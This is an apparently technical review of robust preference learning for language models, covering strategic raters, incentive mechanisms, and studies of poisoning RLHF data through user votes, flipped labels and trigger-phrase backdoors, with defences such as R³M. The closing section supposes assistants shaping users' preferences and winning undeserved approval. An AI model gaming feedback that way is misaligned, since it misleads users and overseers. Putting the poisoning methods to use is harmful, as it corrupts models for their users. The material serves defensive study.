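People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times carry information that choices don't. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use them to help a transformer infer a new person's θ from a few examples without retraining. They prove that their model, a single layer with linear attention, remains biased for some people if it sees only choices, even with unlimited examples. This is because choices depend nonlinearly on θ, but the layer can only apply a fixed linear map to their average. Adding response times removes this obstacle. The limit is specific to this architecture, since logistic regression can recover θ from enough varied choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

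Response times might help distinguish a user whose preferences have changed from one whose feedback is under attack. In the simplest diffusion model of decision-making, evidence builds up at random until it reaches one of two limits. Choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the average decision time is proportional to tanh(u/2)/u, where u is the difference in reward. Compared with a tie, the average decision time is about 40% shorter when the difference is 3 but only 2% shorter when it is 0.5.

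Response time depends on the size of u but not its sign. When the user's weights swap, u goes from 0.5 to −0.5 and response times stay the same, so they can't distinguish a real change from an attack. They would be more useful if the adversary tried to make a user with a strong preference look indifferent, because the choices would be evenly split but still fast. They could also expose a faked gradual reversal. A user who really changed from u = 3 to u = −3 would pass through a period of slow decisions, whereas the attacked user would stay fast throughout.

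Sun and colleagues' theory relies on a model of how people decide and doesn't include an adversary. A distracted user may be slow to answer even an easy question, and a program that submits false answers can delay each one by any amount.

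## Raters who misreport to steer the result

The adversaries in the last two sections have a limited budget for corrupting feedback and want only to make the learner do badly. A strategic rater misreports when doing so brings the result closer to their own preferences, and may falsify every answer, so no budget applies. But designers can make honesty the rater's best option by choosing what economists call strategyproof rules.

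Suppose five raters decide how much weight an assistant should put on brevity. Four want 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the fifth wants 0.9. Averaging honest reports gives 0.58. If the fifth rater reports 2.5 instead, the average rises to 0.9, the weight that rater wanted.

Capping reports at 1 would keep this rater from pushing the average above 0.6, but the others can misreport in response. The rater who wants 0.4 might report 0, those who want 0.6 and 0.9 might report 1, and the remaining two might report 0.25 each. The average is then a reasonable 0.5, and no rater can do better by changing their own report, even though all five reports are false.

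The median of the honest reports is 0.5, and it stays there if the fifth rater reports 2.5. A rater who wants a result above the median can move the median only by reporting a value below it, which would lower it. If each rater wants the result to be as close as possible to a favourite value, nobody gains by lying.

Raters who only compare outcomes can't give a numerical score, but they can still exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when raters have different aims that the system doesn't observe, RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, which ranks outcomes by how many comparisons they win. Suppose three raters prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. If each rater compares every pair once, A wins 8 comparisons and B wins 7. If the two B supporters falsely rank A last, A wins only 6 and B comes first.

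### Medians of several weights

With several weights, the system can take the median of each one separately. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes that this "coordinate-wise" median is strategyproof. But if three raters want (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it returns (0, 0, 0), which gives no weight to anything they value. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the raters' vectors, avoids this problem but isn't strategyproof.

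*Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) cites a result that taking the median of each weight separately gives a total distance at most √d times the smallest possible, where d is the number of weights. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) proves that, with at least three raters, no other strategyproof rule that treats all raters alike has a better worst-case ratio.

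These results assume that raters want the learned weights to be close to their own. In practice, raters care about what the assistant does with the weights. Suppose it must choose between answer a, with features (0.5, 0.5), and answer b, with features (0.75, 0). Three raters have weights (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0) and (0.5, 1). The median weights are (0.6, 0.4), so a scores 0.50, b scores 0.45, and the assistant picks a. The first rater prefers b, valuing it at 0.75 and a at 0.70. If this rater reports a second weight of 0, the medians become (0.6, 0) and the assistant picks b. The learned weights are now further from the rater's own, but the rater likes the outcome better.

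### The price of strategyproofness

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about the result. Each of k raters has a preference vector θ_i and judges n fixed pairs of outcomes. A strategic rater answers as if θ_i were some other vector. These false answers follow the Bradley–Terry model just as honest ones do, so their pattern doesn't reveal the misreporting. The system then looks for the policy, or rule for choosing outcomes, with the highest average reward across raters.

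A single rater can ruin the result of a method that adds up the reported rewards. Suppose four raters put a weight of 0.25 on the first of three features and ignore the other two, while the fifth puts a weight of 1 on the second feature only. Answer a has features (0.9999, 0, 0) and answer b has (0, 0.01, 0.99995). Honest reports favour a, with a total reward of about 1 compared with 0.01 for b. But the fifth rater gets nothing from a, and can change the result by claiming to care only about the third feature, which no rater values. This raises b's score to 0.99995, so b wins and the raters lose 99% of the total reward they would have received from a.

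The loss in Kleine Buening and colleagues' construction can't exceed BL, where B and L are the largest allowed lengths of the weight and feature vectors, although they describe this kind of result as almost arbitrarily bad. The construction also works only if the other four raters have weak preferences. If each had a weight of 1 on the first feature, a would score about 4 and the fifth rater couldn't overturn it.

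With k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case, however much data it has. To prove this, Kleine Buening and colleagues give every outcome its own feature, so raters can rank the outcomes in any order. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost nothing. The learning method then works as a voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof voting rule either always follows one fixed voter or never chooses more than two outcomes. If the rule follows one voter whose favourite is worth almost nothing to everyone else, the total reward is about 1, while an outcome that the others all want would give almost k. A rule restricted to two outcomes fails when nobody likes either of them.

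Following a randomly chosen rater, or "random dictatorship", is strategyproof, but it can lose most of the total reward. Suppose five raters have different favourites but share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice has a total reward of 4.95, while a randomly chosen rater's favourite gives only about 1, because it is worth almost nothing to the others. Random dictatorship is the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which studies how to combine reported preferences and leaves out estimation.

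### Judging a policy by its lowest plausible reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it can't test uncertain outcomes. Instead it judges each policy by the lowest reward that policy could plausibly have, an approach called pessimism.

Suppose θ lies in the ellipsoid (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β², where V is the matrix of accumulated evidence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward of an outcome with features φ is

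φᵀθ̂ − β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ).

The square root is the length of φ in the inverse-covariance norm. The robust dueling algorithm RCDB used this length to measure novelty and added a multiple of it as a bonus, because the algorithm could learn from trying uncertain options.

If β = 2, a familiar answer with an estimated reward of 0.9 and a norm of 0.05 has a reward range of 0.8 to 1.0. An unfamiliar answer with an estimate of 1.0 and a norm of 0.3 has a range of 0.4 to 1.6. A pessimistic system compares the lowest rewards and picks the familiar answer, while an optimistic system compares the highest and picks the unfamiliar one.

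Pessimism limits the loss if θ is in the ellipsoid. The chosen policy's true reward is at least its lowest plausible reward, which is at least the best policy's lowest plausible reward. The loss is therefore at most 2β times the norm for the best policy, so the data need to cover that policy well but can be sparse elsewhere.

The drawback appears when the system has little data on good outcomes. Suppose it has 10,000 comparisons that test one feature and 25 that test another. With β = 2, it subtracts 0.02 from the estimated value of each unit of the first feature and 0.4 from each unit of the second. It will then reject an answer that relies on the second feature in favour of one that relies on the first, even if it estimates the rejected answer to be better by 0.3. If the system receives feedback only on the answers it shows, it may never correct this mistake. It will also be slow to adapt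 if users' tastes shift towards something it has little data on.

### The pessimistic median

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the weight vector that makes a rater's answers most probable.) It has three steps:

1. Compute each rater's MLE and an ellipsoid around it.
2. Take one weight vector from each ellipsoid and compute their coordinate-wise median. The medians of all such combinations form a set.
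3. Choose the policy whose lowest reward over that set is highest.

The key assumption is that policies can set the average level of each feature independently, so the possible levels fill a box. If each level can be anywhere from −1 to 1 and the weights are known exactly, the best policy sets a feature to 1 when its median weight is positive and to −1 when it is negative. A rater with a positive weight on a feature wants its median to be positive, and reporting honestly can only help. The earlier choice between a and b violates this assumption, because the assistant can't combine the first feature of b with the second feature of a. Accuracy and brevity may violate it too, if accurate answers need more words.

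With limited data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median and give raters some reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gain from lying is at most of order κ_i√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where κ_i is the largest inverse-covariance norm of any policy, computed from rater i's comparisons. The maximum is over all policies because a lie could lead the system to choose any of them, so protection against lying requires broader data than pessimism alone requires.

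If raters are honest, the loss of average reward is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

with the second term multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The same bound holds if raters follow any strategy that is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the others do. Ignoring constants and the coverage factor, the two terms are equal when n = k³. That means 1,000 comparisons each for 10 raters, but a million each for 100 raters.

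The first term also requires the median of the raters' weights to approach their average as more raters join. This happens if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, but with enough raters the median is −0.1. The method then sets the feature to −1 instead of 1 and loses 0.68 in average reward, however many raters it asks.

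### Weighting raters by their record

When the same raters give feedback repeatedly, a system can also learn whom to trust. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) studied experts who predict yes-or-no events and want to influence the learner's predictions. They looked for rules that make honesty the experts' best strategy and still let the learner predict almost as well as the best expert.

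Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply this idea to RLHF. Each of N raters reports a probability that the first of two answers is better. The system trains on the weighted average of the reports, releases the updated model and learns from its customers' experience which answer they actually preferred. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

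1 − α × (mean squared error of the rater's reports),

where customers' preferences, scored 1 or 0, are the truth.

A rater who believes the truth is 1 with probability q and reports r expects a squared error of

(r − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when r = q. The new weight falls in a straight line as the error rises, so an honest report also gives the highest expected weight. The standard Hedge rule instead multiplies the weight by e^(−η × error), which rewards risk-taking. With η = 1, a rater who believes 0.7 gets the highest expected weight by reporting about 0.81. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) notes that other standard online-learning rules aren't truthful either.

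Hao and Duan measure regret against the single most accurate rater. Plain averaging can have regret proportional to the number of rounds T, because it never shifts weight towards a rater who is always right. Their mechanism has regret of at most 3√(T ln N / 2), where N is the number of raters. With five raters and 100 weekly updates, the bound is about 27, or 0.27 per round. Always predicting 0.5 guarantees regret of at most 0.25 per round, so the bound improves on this only after more than two years.

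Hao and Duan also prove linear regret for the median and argue that it isn't truthful. This doesn't contradict the five-rater example, because Hao and Duan assume that each rater wants their own report to be the one chosen. Under that assumption, raters do best by all giving the same report, whatever they believe.

### What a good record measures

Hao and Duan assume that raters want to maximise their total weight over time. But a rater's influence depends on their share of all raters' weight. Suppose many other raters report 1 and one rater thinks both outcomes are equally likely. If the outcome is 0, the others lose weight, so being accurate raises this rater's share more than it would if the outcome were 1. With α = 0.12, the rater maximises their expected share by reporting about 0.47 instead of 0.5. Freeman and colleagues build on wagering mechanisms, in which participants win stakes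 from one another according to their accuracy.

Raters may also plan ahead. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) points out that a forecaster may misreport in some rounds to gain influence much later. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), one standard algorithm keeps such experts' reports within order 1/√T of their beliefs. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) aims for exact honesty from experts who may care about any future round.

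None of this stops a rater who wants influence only to steer the result. Someone who wants the assistant to favour a certain brand could answer honestly for 90 weeks and then use the accumulated weight to promote that brand. The theorem doesn't cover this rater, who is willing to lose weight to get a result they prefer.

Scoring raters against customers' choices also changes what they report. Hao and Duan's model treats a rater's own preference and their belief about customers as the same, but the two can differ. Suppose customers choose the more accurate answer 62% of the time. A rater who reports 0.62 has an expected squared error of about 0.236, while one who honestly reports a personal preference of 0.38 has an expected squared error of about 0.293. With five raters and 500 rounds, the second rater's weight falls to about a fifth of the first's. The mechanism therefore rewards raters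 for predicting the majority, which suits a company that wants to forecast demand but not one that wants to hear from minorities.

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) apply the same rule to questions with right answers, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is busy. Road sensors or network records later show the right answer. If this data is wrong with probability at most ε, independently of the reports, a worker's best report differs from their belief by at most ε, and the average regret rises by at most 2ε. With 5% errors, for example, a worker who believes a road is congested with probability 0.7 does best by reporting 0.68.

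The mechanism can take a long time to give a better worker more weight than an established one. Suppose a newcomer starts with a tenth of the established worker's weight and has a mean squared error 0.1 lower. With the settings for five workers and 500 rounds, the bound on the time the newcomer needs to overtake is about 430 rounds. A worker whose accuracy has declined can therefore keep a large influence for most of the 500 rounds.

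Hao and Duan also developed a version that uses feedback from only one worker per round and still has regret of order √T. They tested their methods by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict whether radio channels were busy. The training labels were made by combining the workers' reports, and the new mechanism had the highest success rate, followed by the median. The workers' beliefs came from radio measurements, so the experiment doesn't show how people with opinions and motives would behave.

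If a system never learns the true answers, it can only compare raters with one another. Hao and Duan show that a common statistical method for estimating both the truth and each rater's reliability can reward misreporting. When everyone else gives the same answer, a rater who privately disagrees gains weight by giving that answer too.

### Bonuses and test questions

Some raters give bad answers just to save effort. Companies often catch them with golden questions, whose answers the company already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that can't observe how carefully an annotator works. The company estimates the annotator's care from n golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a threshold.

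If the annotator's level of care were fixed above the threshold, the chance of failing the test would fall exponentially with n. But a more precise test also makes it safer to work less carefully. The annotator reduces effort until the level of care is only about √(log n / n) above the threshold, and the chance of failing then falls as

1/√(n log n).

Ignoring constants, that is about 4.7% with 100 questions and 0.33% with 10,000. The company's loss from not being able to observe effort shrinks at the same slow rate. Paying in proportion to the average score makes this loss shrink faster, as 1/n, but gives the company less control over how much care the annotator takes.

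According to Liu and colleagues, good golden questions have clear answers and look like ordinary questions. They tested this with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Each person chose the safer of two responses in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions, and received a bonus for getting both golden questions right. For half of the participants, the golden questions were pairs on which a reward model was almost certain. The other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular response.

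| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven if passed | Accuracy if failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless people by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the instructed ones. But if half of each group had failed, the standard error of the 4.1-point difference would be about 5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone was eligible for the bonus, so the experiment also doesn't show whether bonuses make people more careful.

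Ordinary preference data are harder to check. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that in three of the four datasets they studied, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 of an annotator's answers, because most of the comparisons were close. They propose asking annotators some questions twice. If annotators repeat an answer 95% of the time when they are careful and guess when they are not, someone who is careful on 80% of questions repeats 86% of their answers.

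Neither golden questions nor consistency checks catch a rater who wants to steer the result. Almost everyone agrees on the answers to golden questions, so this rater can answer them honestly and lie on contested questions. A rater who always answers according to the same false weights is also as consistent as an honest one.

### Collusion, fake accounts and unstable preferences

Most of these guarantees cover only a rater who deviates alone. Raters who coordinate can manipulate even a strategyproof rule. In the example where three raters want (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is at a distance of 1 from each rater's preferred point. If the first two both report (0.5, 0.5, 0), the median moves there, which is about 0.71 from the point each of them wants and 1.22 from the point the third wants.

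With a single weight, the median resists such agreements but not fake accounts. The fifth rater in the opening example could open four more accounts and report 0.9 from all five. The median of the nine reports would then be 0.9, as this rater wants, even though all five accounts report the rater's true preference. So even a strategyproof rule needs a way to ensure that each person counts only once.

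The theory also assumes that each rater has a stable preference to report or hide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that answers in preference datasets often don't reflect one. In experiments on two datasets, inconsistency was biased in particular directions. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points. Incentives for honesty can't correct this error, because these annotators may have no settled preference to report. Removing them could also silence people who find the questions hard or whose views are changing.

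## How much false feedback changes a language model

A few hundred false votes can change a small language model's answers on one subject with almost no effect on its general abilities. Researchers have measured such effects in models with up to 14 billion parameters, usually by mixing false feedback into a dataset and training the model on it once. The results vary widely with the model, the subject and the attacker's access to the data.

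### One user's votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with only an ordinary user's access. The attacker chooses what to ask and votes answers up or down, but the model writes the answers. The attack therefore works only if the attacker can get the model to give the false answer some of the time, because otherwise there is no false answer to vote for.

In their main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from the UltraFeedback dataset. The researchers used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from votes on single answers instead of comparisons between answers. They then asked the model questions without the attacker's framing.

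Before training, the model chose a false statement about a fictional animal over a true one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The trained model also chose insecure code over secure code 53% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% and 53% results show that the model had lost its preference for the right answer, but not that it had come to prefer the wrong one.

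The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. The insecure code appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions, but the false facts hardly appeared in the model's answers with datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of the examples were false. With 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model already does sometimes, such as writing careless code, than to override facts it has learned.

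An attacker who could write the training examples directly was far more effective. With the same 200 examples, the model chose the false statement 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Restricting users to votes therefore gives substantial protection, at least against false facts.

The training method also matters. With DPO, the figures were 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues describe these figures as comparable to the KTO result, but they are several times smaller.

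After the attack on facts about the fictional animal, the model's score on a short, unrelated test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed at about 60%. A provider that checks each update only against general benchmarks would miss this kind of attack.

### What the experiment assumed about the provider

In the main experiment, one user supplied a tenth of all the feedback, which would be impossible on a large service. Hillel and colleagues therefore varied the amounts of false and honest feedback in the financial-news test. One hundred false examples had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples. The researchers conclude that the number of false examples matters more than their share of the feedback.

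That result may not hold for a service with millions of votes, because the experiment stopped at a ratio of 1 to 100. The ordinary examples also came from a general-purpose dataset, and Hillel and colleagues think they failed to cancel the false ones because they were mostly unrelated to the same subject. On a real service, many honest users would ask about the stock market and some would vote against false news, but an obscure subject would not have this protection.

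The experiment also assumed that the provider trains on votes without filtering them or limiting how many come from one account. Commercial providers may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. Hillel and colleagues found that they could get GPT-5 to produce the false answer in 43% of trials, but they didn't train it on the votes.

A provider that retrains continually, as Cursor does, would give an attacker repeated chances to influence the model. If one round of training makes a false answer more common, the attacker has more opportunities to vote for it in the next round. Honest users would also see it more often and could vote it down. A single round of training can't show which effect would be larger.

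### Flipped labels in a fixed dataset

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) examines how many labels in an existing set of comparisons an attacker must flip to make DPO learn a policy of the attacker's choice. It covers log-linear models, which give each answer a probability proportional to e^(ψᵀθ), where ψ is a fixed vector of features and θ is the vector of learned weights.

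Their analysis starts from a simple identity. Let Δψ be the difference in features between two answers, o = ±1 the recorded winner, and m the model's current preference for the first answer, multiplied by DPO's strength parameter β. The comparison contributes

−oβΔψ σ(−om)

to the gradient of the loss, and training moves θ in the opposite direction, towards favouring the recorded winner. Flipping the label replaces this contribution with oβΔψ σ(om). Since σ(om) + σ(−om) = 1, the change is always

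oβΔψ,

whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker who wants training to end at a target θ† therefore needs flips whose changes add up to −g†, where g† is the gradient of the honest data at the target.

If feature vectors have length at most 1, each flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and ‖g†‖ = 2, the minimum is 10 flips, which is enough only if they all shift the gradient in exactly the right direction. If the flips shift it in directions at right angles to one another, their combined effect grows as the square root of their number, and the attacker needs at least 100. A dataset with many near-identical comparisons is therefore easier to attack than a varied one.

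Yang and colleagues tested two attack algorithms on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one test they flipped 7 of 50 labels, or 14%, and retrained. The attacked policy's answer probabilities differed from the honest policy's by about 0.224 and from the target policy's by 0.012, measured as the sum of absolute differences. They had created the target by flipping seven labels, so they knew it was reachable. The test shows that the algorithms can find the right flips, but not how many flips a particular harmful goal would take. The researchers also did not train a full language model, whose features change as it learns. In such a model, a flip still has an exact effect on the gradient, but that effect depends on the model's current state.

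### Earlier attacks with more access

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already shown that a small share of false data could have a large effect, but their attacker had more control. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, the attacker could see the dataset and choose which labels to flip. The researchers trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on 30,000 comparisons of how harmful two answers were. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90, was enough to raise the lowest-rated answer above the others or push the highest-rated one below them. The reward model's accuracy on other comparisons hardly changed.

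Wu and colleagues also used the attacked reward models to train language models. Without an attack, the language model chose a randomly selected target answer less than 1% of the time. With 1% of the labels flipped, it chose it 93% of the time, and with 5% flipped, 99% of the time. They ran these experiments only once because of the cost.

Other kinds of data were harder to attack. In Atari games, attacks that flipped 5% of the labels succeeded nearly 50% of the time. In two of three simulated robot tasks, attackers had to flip 10% to succeed just over 50% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute the safety dataset's vulnerability to its limited range of prompts and answers. Many comparisons involved identical answers, so an attacker could flip a group of them at once. This fits Yang and colleagues' later result that flips have the largest combined effect when they push in the same direction.

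Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, compared 21 language models. In one test, the attacker rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of a dataset to mention a company or political topic, and added a short trigger phrase to the prompts. After DPO training, Fu and colleagues measured how much more often the model mentioned the target when the phrase appeared. These are the increases, in percentage points, for five of the models:

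| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 47.0 | 22.5 | 0.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 | 81.9 |

The same share of false data had almost no effect on one model and a very large effect on another. Larger models were not consistently less vulnerable. The larger Llama-2 model was less vulnerable than the smaller one, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model was more vulnerable than the 4-billion-parameter version. Without the trigger phrase, most models behaved almost normally. Fu and colleagues also found that the effect could spread to trigger phrases that weren't in the false data.

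They reported a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the size of the effect. Hillel and colleagues later found that the number of false examples matters more than the share. This is worse for large providers, because it would mean that collecting more feedback on other subjects doesn't dilute an attack.

### Why a few false labels can be enough

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, of which 2,000 are about a popular subject and 20 are about an obscure one. On both subjects, honest users prefer answer A to answer B about 62% of the time. On the popular subject, A wins 1,240 comparisons, so an attacker has to flip 241 of them to put B ahead. On the obscure subject, A wins about 12, so the attacker has to flip only three, or 0.03% of the dataset.

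In Yang and colleagues' terms, each honest comparison that contradicts the attacker's target adds to g†, the pull that the flips must cancel. Comparisons about other things add little or nothing. This may also explain an apparent conflict in the literature. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and others in which the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset's size. That attacker wants to impose a whole policy, which honest data contradict everywhere. An attacker who only wants to change one obscure answer has much less contradicting data to counteract.

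Public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes have the same weakness. If a new model has won 255 of 500 comparisons with a rival, 11 extra votes for the rival would reverse their order. If it has won 25,500 of 50,000, reversing the order would take 1,001 extra votes.

In theory, robust dueling bandit algorithms can tolerate about √T flips in T comparisons before the order of their regret bound increases. For 30,000 comparisons, that is about 173 flips, nearly twice as many as Wu and colleagues needed. Their result doesn't contradict the theory, because they attacked ordinary training, not a robust algorithm. Regret is also a sum of losses over all rounds, so if a question comes up ten times in 30,000 rounds, getting it badly wrong every time hardly affects the total, even if the answer is dangerous.

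Uncertainty weights would reduce the influence of false labels on obscure subjects, but their guarantee assumes linear rewards and fixed features. Wu and colleagues tested linear and neural reward models on the same Amazon product reviews. Both models were about 92% accurate on honest data, but the attacker had to flip 10% of the labels to fully control the linear model and only 5% to fully control the neural one. A theorem about linear reward models may therefore overstate the robustness of neural ones.

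### Treating false labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own correction term. Their method, R³M, replaces the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded result with

σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δ_i),

and adds a penalty λ|δ_i| to the loss, so that most corrections stay at zero. If the reward model gives the recorded winner a large enough lead, no correction is necessary. Otherwise the best correction is

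δ_i = log(1/λ − 1) − (r(winner) − r(loser)).

The method caps the pull of each comparison on the reward model at λ and takes almost no extra computation. In ordinary training, the pull is one minus the predicted probability of the recorded result. When λ = 0.4, the cap reduces the pull of a label that contradicts a predicted lead of 3 from 0.95 to 0.4. It reduces the pull of a label on a pair that the model considers equal only from 0.5 to 0.4.

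R³M works best against labels that contradict what the model has already learned. A false label on an obscure subject contradicts very little, so it keeps most of its influence. R³M would also be slower to learn from an honest user whose preferences have just changed, because that user's answers look like outliers.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a finite set of prompts and answers, each with its own reward. If s of n comparisons are corrupted by a bounded amount and there are m prompt–answer pairs, the squared error is of order (s + m)/n, so up to about m false labels don't change its order. But this error is averaged over the comparisons in the data. If the estimated difference in reward is wrong by 5 on 0.1% of the comparisons and right on the rest, the average squared error is only 0.025. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that every correction δ_i is zero, which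 turns the method into ordinary logistic regression with a limit on the rewards. The evidence that the corrections help therefore comes from the experiments.

Those experiments included a language model, Llama-2 7B, trained with DPO on human comparisons. Another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged its answers to 800 prompts against those of the model before preference training:

| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
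|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after filtering the data | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R³M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

R³M gave positive corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, and Claude agreed with those labels less often than with the others. The gains of about 4 points are modest, given that each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. R³M also did better than DPO when Bukharin and colleagues flipped labels at random, but they didn't test it on a language model against an attacker who chose which labels to flip.

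They came closer to a targeted attack in simulated robot tasks, where they flipped the labels on the clearest comparisons. In one task, with 12.5% of the labels flipped, the robot achieved 84% of the return it would have achieved with the true reward without R³M, and 87% with it. With 25% flipped, those figures fell to 9% and 21%.

Wu and colleagues tried several standard defences, including removing the comparisons that the reward model fitted worst, but none significantly affected the attack on the safety dataset. If enough false labels agree with one another, the reward model learns to fit them, so they are no longer among the worst-fitted comparisons.

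### Guarantees for a corrupted share

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows an attacker to inspect the dataset and change any share ε of it, including both features and labels. The method repeatedly drops the share ε of comparisons that fit the current estimate worst and refits the reward to the rest. When the data don't cover every feature well, it also builds a region of plausible rewards and chooses a policy pessimistically.

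How much reward the attacker can cost depends on how well the honest data cover the features. The third column ignores everything except ε:

| What the data must cover | Loss grows roughly as | For ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction of the features | ε | 0.01 |
| The directions the best policy uses (generalised coverage ratio) | √ε | 0.10 |
| The directions the best policy uses (relative condition number) | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |

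The last two conditions measure coverage differently, and neither always implies the other.

The first guarantee also requires the coverage of the least-covered direction to be at least 5ε, where ε is the fraction of the data that is false, so thinner coverage allows less false data. If the reward model has d features and the feature vector has length at most 1, this coverage can't exceed 4/d. With 4,096 features, the guarantee applies only if at most 0.02% of the data is false. Ignoring constants, it would also require about 100 billion comparisons.

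Mandal and colleagues assume known features and linear rewards, and test their method only in a simulated grid world. They leave language models to future work. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the theory to several agents, each with its own preferences. They bound how much any agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone. The bound grows roughly as ε if the data cover every relevant policy, and as √ε if they cover only an equilibrium and one agent's departures from it. The algorithms for both results need too much computation to be practical. A faster one keeps the √ε rate but guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices. These results are theorems about linear games and do not yet apply directly to language models.

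### Asking more people

Providers can also make attacks harder by changing how they collect feedback. Wu and colleagues point out that 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 question–answer pairs behind the safety dataset, so four dishonest ones could corrupt nearly 6% of it. They recommend using more annotators, giving each a smaller share of the work, and taking a majority vote on every comparison.

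If five of the 70 annotators, chosen at random, judged each pair, the four dishonest ones would form a majority on only about 0.07% of pairs. This would require five times as many judgements. The protection is weaker on close questions, where honest annotators disagree and one or two false votes can decide the result. It is also hard to use with votes from ordinary users, because usually only one person sees each conversation. A provider would have to show the same answers to other people, which costs money and may raise privacy problems.

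## Systems that shape the feedback they learn from

Guarantees for robust learning usually assume that the learner's actions don't affect the amount of preference drift (the path length P_T) or false feedback (the corruption budget C). In practice, an assistant's answers can change what its users want and can win approval they don't deserve, so both quantities can depend on the learner's own choices.

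The path length and the number of misleading votes can also grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. If every answer moves a user's weights by 0.001, the path length is 10 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million. If 2% of answers win undeserved approval, 10,000 rounds contain 200 misleading votes, but the robust dueling algorithm RCDB can tolerate only √T, which is 100. In either case, the bounds no longer guarantee that average regret shrinks.

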